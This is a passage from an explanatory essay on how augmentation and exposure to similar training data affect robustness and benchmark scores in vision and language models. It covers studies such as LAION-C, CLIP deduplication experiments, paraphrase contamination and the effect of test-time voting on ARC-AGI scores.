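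Web data and augmentation can both expose a model to a test shift such as blur. Researchers know what an augmentation recipe does and can switch it off, but a blurry web photo usually has no sharp original in the dataset, and nobody knows how many such photos there are. Studies of web data are therefore direct evidence about exposure but only indirect evidence about augmentation.

### Six distortions that should be rare on the web

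Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, the collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They then designed six distortions that they thought too artificial to be common even on the web:

- Mosaic divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with another picture of similar average colour.
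- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other pictures onto it.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 by 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern.

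Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle. This produced about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images.

To measure how far the new pictures are from LAION, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network turns every picture into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in two collections:

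$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Two identical collections have an FID of zero. The FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The FID result suggests that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models, but the FID compares whole collections of pictures. It would barely change if LAION contained a few thousand glitched pictures. Some probably exist online, since Li and colleagues based their Glitched distortion on a public program. Even a few examples can matter a lot, as Mintun and colleagues found with impulse noise. Searching LAION for the nearest match to each distorted picture would be a stricter test.

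Li and colleagues also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. This argument is weaker because they chose distortions that models found hard and set the top intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of ImageNet-C-bar to that of ImageNet-C.

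### Can anyone still tell what is in the picture?

A distortion that destroys the picture will produce low accuracy no matter how common it was in the training data. This is a serious objection to LAION-C, because at the highest intensity its stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object.

Li and colleagues answered it by fine-tuning a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the test's distortions applied. The model was therefore trained on the distortions but not on the test images. If the distortions had removed the information needed for classification, this fine-tuning could not have helped much. The table shows average accuracy over the five intensities. The last column gives the best of the 18 models the researchers list scores for, without fine-tuning on the distortions.

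| Distortion | ViT-H before (%) | ViT-H after (%) | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
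| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The answer is convincing for most of the distortions. On Vertical Lines, for example, fine-tuning removed nearly 90% of the errors, so most of them were not due to lost information. After fine-tuning, the network still got a third of the pictures wrong on Stickers and about half wrong on the strongest mosaics. Some of those pictures may be unsolvable. For Stickers and Geometric Shapes, the researchers' breakdown by intensity contradicts their averages, so it is unclear at what intensity these two distortions become too hard.

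The remaining information may not be in the object itself. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned network probably relies on cues that people would not use, such as the visible background. For example, a network could correctly label a picture "boat" from a strip of water without recognising the boat.

The experiment also shows how easily training on LAION-C could make it obsolete. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis, and Hendrycks and Dietterich made a similar request for ImageNet-C.

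### People and models on the same pictures

The human scores in the table come from 19 people who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. Each person saw 600 pictures, apparently with only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The "best person" is therefore the best of a small group and not the same person in every row.

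Averaged over the six distortions, the best model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The models' lead comes entirely from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, and people and models score close to each other on the other three.

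Exposure may explain part of that lead too. The top-scoring models belong to the EVA family, which learns partly by filling in hidden pieces of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this prepares a model for partly covered objects. BEiT-v2, another family trained this way, only partly fits that explanation. Its larger version scored 43.8% on Stickers, higher than most models, but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, not far above chance (about 6%).

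People and models also made different mistakes. Their agreement was scored by how often both were right or both were wrong about the same picture, corrected for chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. No model scored much above 0.45, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that a model recognizes these pictures the way people do.

LAION-C ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order between tests. The models differ in architecture, data and augmentation, so the reversals can't be traced to any one of these.

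### Removing training pictures that resemble the test

Researchers can also leave the test unchanged and remove pictures similar to the test images from the training data. Each comparison requires training a new model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute, but this method directly measures the effect of exposure to those pictures.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied train-test similarity for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing their features in a trained network. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, but only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

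That difference alone doesn't prove that exposure helps, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. So the researchers removed the closest pictures and retrained CLIP. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was closer still:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

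Deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures left data that were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet is, and CLIP's accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Repeating the procedure for ImageNet-R deleted 5.7 million pictures and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ordinary accuracy as this CLIP model, would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scores roughly 36 points higher, and the deleted pictures explain only about 5 of those points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity to the test was not the main reason for CLIP's robustness. They also pointed out a gap in the experiment. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they deleted very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

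### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers closed that gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). They removed almost all sketches, paintings and graphics, whatever their subject. They called such pictures renditions and defined them by their flat or simplified textures. They classed pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and mixed cases as ambiguous.

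Researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting the thresholds so that about 98% of the pictures assigned to a style belonged to it. At least 7.9% of LAION consisted of renditions, or about 14% by a looser estimate, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset from the 2023 experiment after the deletions.

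The test sets were also mixed. ImageNet-R, for example, contained some natural pictures, so the researchers cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers. They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Natural pictures (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
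| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural pictures, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural pictures, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Training CLIP without renditions cut its accuracy on them by more than half but did not lower its accuracy on natural images. The relative loss on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more natural images would make up for the missing renditions.

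The strict filter also discarded the ambiguous pictures, but this is unlikely to have caused any of the loss. The mixed datasets leave out those pictures too, and adding renditions was enough to restore the full accuracy.

The two experiments are consistent if a model mainly needs examples of the style rather than near-copies of the test pictures. The share of renditions matters less than their presence, since training on a random sample of LAION, with perhaps 8% to 14% renditions, worked almost as well as training on a mixture with 28%.

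CLIP's scores on sketches and cartoons therefore mostly show that a model trained on drawings can classify drawings, and are much weaker evidence of generalisation from photographs. Some generalisation occurred, since 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more natural pictures also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Neither experiment removed blurry, noisy or compressed pictures. The researchers expect other shifts to behave like renditions, but it is still unknown how much of a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score comes from exposure to such pictures in training.

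### Reworded test questions

By analogy with image augmentation, a reworded test question is a language model's counterpart of a familiar corruption. Web text may repeat a test question because someone copied it or happened to pose the same problem, not because a developer chose to alter the training data. Some experiments below apply text augmentation operations, such as paraphrasing, to test questions rather than training data.

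Developers usually try to keep test questions out of training data by searching for shared runs of words or characters, but this method easily misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on rephrased test questions. The models reached GPT-4's level on three popular tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school maths problems). This shows how far deliberate training on paraphrases can raise a score, but the study doesn't measure how much paraphrases in training data have raised the scores of ordinary models.

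In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for paraphrases of test questions that had entered training data by accident. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data for Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve a test question.

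They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the published filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Some duplicates of MBPP problems are to be expected, since one task is to flatten a nested list and any large collection of code will contain solutions to that.

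To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a test and then evaluated it on both halves. They made the altered copies by, for example, paraphrasing the questions, reordering the clues or swapping the details. The table gives accuracy on the half that had no copies in the fine-tuning data. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

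| Fine-tuning data | MuSR (%) | ZebraLogic (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Altered copies of the other half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training a model on altered versions of some questions improved its performance on the other questions just as much as on those it had trained on. Removing every leaked question from a test would therefore not remove the advantage. Training on texts that only covered similar topics did not help. The altered versions came with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may come from learning its reasoning.

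How much paraphrases help varies between tests. On ZebraLogic, altered copies didn't help, and combining all three kinds of alteration lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. The researchers suggest that this combination moved the puzzles too far from the test. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half of the test.

These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion. They estimated from their search that any given MBPP problem has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. On the other 125 MuSR questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the copies.

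The number of copies per question is realistic, but together they made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, all for one test. Part of Olmo 3's 11-point gap arose because the model fine-tuned without the copies got worse during training.

Some developers now look for paraphrases in their own data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders can't run this check on a model whose training data is private.

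### Practising the type of question

Training on the same type of question can also improve a model's test results, even if the test questions themselves never appeared in its training data in any form. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this effect with 56 language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They suspected that models trained after November 2023 had received more of this training, since developers had begun to include question-and-answer data in pre-training.

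They modelled accuracy $A$ as a function of the computing power used in pre-training, $C$:

$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The number of interest, $\theta$, is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

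The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little.

Fine-tuning only some of the older models on this material also created such a lead, putting them 9 points ahead of the others on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Training both groups further removed the difference.

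Changing the question format was enough to create or nearly erase the newer models' lead. On two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, a model normally gets credit if it assigns the highest probability to the correct answer text as a continuation of the question. Newer models led by at most about one point in this format. When the researchers listed the answer options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the lead grew to 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Making the opposite change to MMLU cut the lead there from about 7 points to less than one. The lead seems to reflect skill with the multiple-choice format rather than greater knowledge.

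This closely resembles the image comparisons in which one model led because of its training recipe, except that here the models differ in practice material rather than altered copies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating. A model that is good at multiple-choice questions does have a real skill, but its MMLU score mixes that skill with knowledge. These results come from models of up to 70 billion parameters and may not describe the much stronger models released since.

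### Changing the names and numbers

If a model has memorised a test question, changing the question's details should reveal this. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, applied this idea to GSM8K by turning 100 of its questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution method. All 25 models tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the paper suggests that language models have limited logical reasoning.

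Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. They objected that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, because a model that finds one version hard will probably struggle with the rest. Their statistical model therefore gives each template $q$ its own difficulty, $u_q$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_q$$

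$V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of changing the details. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the usual 5% level.

The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with the numbers 12 and 30 scores about 2.6, and one with 120 and 300 scores about 4.6. When they added this measure to the statistical model, about half of the eight significant effects disappeared.

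The effect also depended on the wording of the instructions. The researchers tried four other prompts, some of which asked the model to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of these four prompts.

With only 100 templates, the test can't reliably detect a small drop, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that a model performs equally well on both versions. Some models did get worse for reasons other than larger numbers, but the overall decline in the original study is weaker evidence of memorisation than it first seemed. All 20 models are non-proprietary and date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current systems from the result.

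Training can make altered questions familiar to a model, just as it can with blurred pictures. The templates are public, and *LPDS* (2026), a newer robustness test, already reuses them with longer lists of names and objects. Anyone could also use the templates to generate training problems. A model trained on enough of these problems would do well on new versions of the 100 questions, but its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles other changes.

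## How much of a score on abstract reasoning puzzles comes from augmentation?

Augmentation can affect a score on the ARC-AGI puzzles during both training and testing. A network trains on altered copies of each puzzle, and at test time it answers many altered copies of the same question and chooses its final answer by vote. In one study, voting raised a small network's score from 29% to 40%, so it accounts for about a quarter of the final score. Training on altered copies probably matters more, but its share is harder to measure.

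### What an ARC-AGI task looks like

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles in 2019, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three, each with an input grid and an output grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and gets two attempts to apply it to a new input grid.

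Every task follows a different rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for a particular task. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic, which children usually have before age four. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Some tasks are public, for training or for researchers to evaluate their own models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, withholds the rest. The semi-private tasks are not online, but they could leak because companies' models receive them during official tests. ARC Prize uses the private tasks only to score the competition.

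### Why rotating or recolouring a puzzle usually works

Suppose a task's rule $f$ is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. A program can turn every grid in the task, inputs and outputs alike, by a quarter turn clockwise. The cells now slide to the left, which is an equally reasonable rule for a puzzle. In general, if $g$ is the alteration, the altered task follows the rule

$$f_g = g \circ f \circ g^{-1}$$

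The rule for a rotated or recoloured puzzle is to undo the alteration, apply the original rule, and alter the result in the same way. Each altered demonstration pair fits this rule exactly. Unlike blurring a photograph, rotating or recolouring a puzzle loses no information.

A square grid has eight orientations, counting reflections, and ten colours can be permuted in about 3.6 million ways. One task therefore has up to about 29 million versions.

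Recolouring fails if the rule depends on the numbers behind the colours. ARC files store colours as digits from 0 to 9. Suppose a task's demonstrations turn 1 into 2 and 3 into 4, and the test shows a 5. The rule is "add one", so the answer is 6. If recolouring swaps 2 with 7 and 6 with 9, the demonstrations turn 1 into 7 and 3 into 4, and the correct answer for 5 becomes 9, which no solver could infer. Such rules are probably rare in ARC-AGI, because people see the puzzles as colours, and colours have no natural order.

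A rule that names a colour, such as "delete the red object", still works after recolouring only if the program recolours the demonstrations too. If it recolours only the test input, the solver will look for a red object that isn't there.

### One small grid, five copies and a vote

Test-time augmentation means running a model on several altered copies of one test input and combining the answers. The invented example below uses the rule that coloured cells fall to the bottom, with 0 for an empty cell. The test input and its correct output are

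$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The program makes five altered copies, the model answers each one, and the program reverses the alteration in each answer. A slash separates the two rows of a grid.

| Alteration | Input to the model | Model's answer | Answer after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 / 0 2 | 1 0 / 0 2 | 1 0 / 0 2 |
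| Quarter turn clockwise, 1 becomes 4 and 2 becomes 7 | 0 4 / 7 0 | 4 0 / 7 0 | 0 0 / 1 2 |
| Mirrored left to right | 0 1 / 2 0 | 0 0 / 2 1 | 0 0 / 1 2 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 0 2 / 1 0 | 0 2 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 2 |
| 1 and 2 swapped | 2 0 / 0 1 | 0 0 / 2 1 | 0 0 / 1 2 |

The model fails on the original puzzle, where it moves nothing, and on the flipped one, where it loses a cell. These two wrong answers differ from each other, but its three correct answers match once the program reverses the alterations, so the correct grid wins with three votes.

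Real systems use hundreds of copies. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes a common procedure that ranks candidate answers by votes and breaks ties by the model's average confidence. The official measure, pass@2, counts a puzzle as solved if either of the top two candidates is right. Pass@1 uses only the top candidate.

Voting across augmented copies of a puzzle can't correct a mistake that the model keeps making. It can also miss a right answer that the model gives on only a few copies. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), one version of a small network had the right answer among its top 1,000 candidates for 46.4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but among its top two for only 28.5%.

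### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score?

In June 2025, researchers at the AI company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. They reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and attributed it to the model's architecture, in which a slow planning module and a fast detail module take turns updating a shared state.

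Two months later, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that the model scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. A model that had only memorised the public tasks would probably have done much worse. The 9-point drop from the public tasks is weak evidence of overfitting, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and chance typically moves a score on 100 tasks by about 5 points. The model scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

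In HRM, every altered version of a task has its own identifier. The network receives one input grid and one identifier at a time, so it never receives the demonstrations together with the test input. It learns what an identifier stands for by training on that version's demonstration pairs.

The network therefore has to train on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. This isn't a leak, because the network doesn't train on the test answers and every solver is allowed to use the demonstrations. But HRM uses them by adjusting its weights, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

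ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Result on public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of HRM | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refining the answer, instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations only | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 altered versions of each task instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum |
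| 30 altered versions of each task | Within 4% of the maximum |

The transformer came close to HRM's score without any tuning, and HRM used more computing power, which may explain part of the remaining gap. HRM's distinctive architecture therefore contributed little. Feeding the answer back into the network for refinement mattered far more, doubling the score between one pass and eight.

The third row helps explain why augmentation matters here. The network got most of its score when trained only on the demonstration pairs from the evaluation set, about three per puzzle. Three examples are easy to memorise, but with 30 altered versions they become about 90, and the network can no longer rely on particular colours or positions. Going from 30 versions to 1,000 adds little, perhaps because the first few dozen already cover all eight orientations and a good variety of colours. Comparing 30 versions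 with 1,000 measures the value of extra copies, but not the value of having any at all.

### How much did voting add for a Tiny Recursive Model?

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplifies HRM to a single network with 7 million parameters. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, December 2025) tested a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released. They ran it in two ways on the 400 public evaluation tasks and scored only its first answer.

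| Test procedure | Puzzles solved | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on the unaltered puzzle | 117 | 29.25% |
| 1,000 altered copies and a vote | 160 | 40.00% |

The vote raised the number of solved puzzles by 43, too many to attribute to chance. Someone who saw only the 40% score would overestimate how often this network solves a puzzle in one try.

The network that scored 29.25% had already trained on 1,000 altered versions of each demonstration pair, so its score still includes the effect of augmentation during training. Roye-Azar and colleagues also trained two new networks, one with augmentation and one without, but stopped both after 0.3% of the normal training schedule. At that point, neither could solve even 1% of the puzzles on a single try. The augmented network produced the right answer at least once in 1,000 tries for 1.63% of the puzzles, against 0.38% for the other. These percentages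 amount to a handful of puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a fully trained model.

In another experiment, Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the network the wrong identifier for each puzzle but kept the 1,000 copies and the vote, and the network solved no puzzles. It evidently relies on the identifier to select the rule rather than inferring the rule from the test grid. The paper also states that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training ones, which is hard to reconcile with this result. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes TRM as training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, just as HRM does.

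### Do the two studies disagree about voting?

ARC Prize concluded that augmentation at test time had "limited impact" for HRM, while Roye-Azar and colleagues found that voting added almost 11 points for TRM. The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. ARC Prize varied the number of altered versions in training and the size of the voting pool, which it could only shrink because HRM can't process a version whose identifier it hasn't trained on. Roye-Azar and colleagues compared the full pool with no vote.

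A simple calculation shows why these can give such different answers. Suppose that each copy of a puzzle leads to the right answer with probability $p = 0.6$ and otherwise always to the same wrong one. If the copies are independent and their number $n$ is odd, the vote is right with probability

$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Copies | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
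| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% |

Cutting the pool from 1,001 copies to 101 lowers the score by 2 points, and cutting it from 101 to 1 lowers it by another 38. An experimenter who tried only the first cut would conclude that voting hardly matters. The gain is smaller in practice because real copies are not independent, and a puzzle that is hard in one orientation is often hard in all of them. If $p$ were below one half, voting would make the result in this example worse.

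ARC Prize used pass@2, which gives credit if either of two answers is right, whereas the TRM comparison used pass@1. The models also differed, so the 10.75 points may not apply to HRM.

ARC Prize found that augmentation in training seemed to matter more than a larger voting pool. The scores of networks trained on more altered copies fell less when the pool shrank, which suggests that their individual answers were better. Voting supplied about a quarter of one network's score. Training on altered copies improved individual answers, but neither study isolates the size of that improvement well.

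### Does augmentation give away part of the test?

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles problems that its developers did not prepare it for. On one view, augmentation defeats part of that purpose. Recognising that a pattern works the same way in blue as in red is a small abstraction, and HRM's developers supplied it to the model through a thousand recoloured copies.

The opposing view is that the puzzles have known symmetries, and that training on altered copies is just one way to make a network respect them. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) instead builds these symmetries into its network's design. The network, CompressARC, treats all colours and orientations alike because a puzzle is equally likely to appear in any of them. It trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time and solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with only 76,000 parameters.

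Freinschlag and colleagues built a network that allows a more direct comparison. HRM and TRM learn a separate internal code for each colour, but the new network uses the same code for every colour and keeps track of where each one appears, so swapping two colours in the input swaps them in the output. It needs only the eight orientations of each puzzle instead of 1,000 altered versions. It scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 44.6% and 7.8% originally reported for TRM. These differences are well within the margin of error.

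TRM therefore seems to have learned little from the colour permutations that a designer couldn't build into a network. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the new network also has fewer parameters and encodes positions differently. The new network can also learn to treat colours differently, because its codes for a task start out the same for every colour but can change separately in training. This helps with rules such as "delete the red object".

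The second view seems more convincing for rotations and recolouring. These changes don't reveal any puzzle's rule, and networks that had all of this help still failed on more than half of the public tasks. But a score obtained this way shows that a network can find rules once people have specified which differences to ignore, not that it could have discovered those symmetries itself. Voting is a separate matter because it adds computation at test time, so a single-pass score is worth reporting alongside the voted score.

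Some augmentation goes beyond symmetry. Re-ARC is a collection of synthetic examples for ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* introduces a similar collection for the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. With the same network and training schedule, the new collection gave clearly better results on ARC-AGI-2 than Re-ARC did. As with images, the data that most resembled the test helped most. Such examples teach a network about particular kinds of rule, so the objection that augmentation gives away part of the test is stronger here.

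Whichever view is right, these scores are poor evidence for a particular architecture. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer matched HRM and TRM after similar training on the puzzles. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant claims that a transformer with 75 million parameters scored about 76% on the public evaluation tasks. It lists augmentation, a better grid representation and reranking of candidate answers among the key techniques, so the gain has several possible causes.

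### Where ARC-AGI scores stand now

The best systems have largely solved the first two versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize (2025) credited the winning competition entries of 2024 and 2025 to deep learning combined with test-time adaptation and data augmentation. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and that the best reached 91.25%.

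General AI models have also improved quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model scored above 90% on both versions in July 2026. A general model can improve for many reasons other than rotations and voting, so this score isn't evidence that those techniques work. One reason may be exposure to ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched digits to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize suspects that such familiarity helps models on these puzzles but can't say by how much.

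The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. A newer version of Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with one that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

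## Which designs for evaluation suites does this sensitivity justify?

The evidence best supports evaluation suites that test models on kinds of shift unlike those available during development, publish a result for each shift, and ask entrants to describe their augmentation. Most of this requires few resources compared with training a model. Suites that fix the training recipe or give models equal practice before the test are suited to narrower questions and need more work or more access.

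### The argument and its premises

If a model's score under a shift depends partly on its exposure to similar data in training, and developers expose their models to different data, a higher score may reflect training that happened to match the test. The model may then have no advantage on the next shift, which matters because people use evaluation suites to predict how models will do on shifts that nobody has tested. The people who run a suite can control exposure, measure it, or make weaker claims based on the scores.

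The premise about exposure has good support for images. Removing drawings from CLIP's training data, for example, cut its accuracy on drawings by more than half. But a model can score worse on an unfamiliar test for other reasons, so a drop doesn't prove that exposure produced the original score. Training on Stylized-ImageNet helps much less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, although its repainted pictures look unlike any of the corruptions in either test. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mainly changes texture, which helps with high-frequency corruptions, and that ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those.

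Whether a suite needs to predict robustness to other shifts depends on who is using it. A company that wants to know whether its cameras work in fog needs only a good fog test. When prediction is the aim, a suite can also fail for reasons unrelated to exposure. Robustness to synthetic corruptions barely predicted performance on household objects in unusual scenes, and controlling augmentation would not make blurred pictures a good test of unusual scenes.

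Differences in augmentation between developers matter only when comparing their models. If every developer used the same augmentation, the ranking would be fair in that respect, but every score would still overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar shifts. In practice, augmentation recipes differ a lot, even among the models that Taori and colleagues classed as standard. For companies with private training data, the evidence is indirect. Newer language models lost nearly all of their lead on two tests once older models were trained on the same type of question, which suggests that developers had originally given the newer and older models different amounts of such training.

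The premises justify doing something about exposure, but they don't settle what.

### Readiness for known shifts and generalisation to unknown ones

One could object that training for known conditions, such as fog, is good engineering and that a rule against it would make products worse.

The objection is right about products, but it concerns readiness, which is how well a model handles shifts its developers prepared it for. Generalisation is how well it handles shifts they did not prepare it for. Testing either one requires new images, but testing generalisation also requires new kinds of shift.

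Suppose a railway company is choosing between two models, P and Q, for inspecting track with cameras whose lenses collect dust. Only P was trained on dusty pictures. The company tests both on new dusty pictures and on ten other distribution shifts that neither developer prepared for.

| Model | Dusty pictures | Average of ten unfamiliar shifts | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 61% | 63.5% |
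| Q | 79% | 67% | 68.1% |

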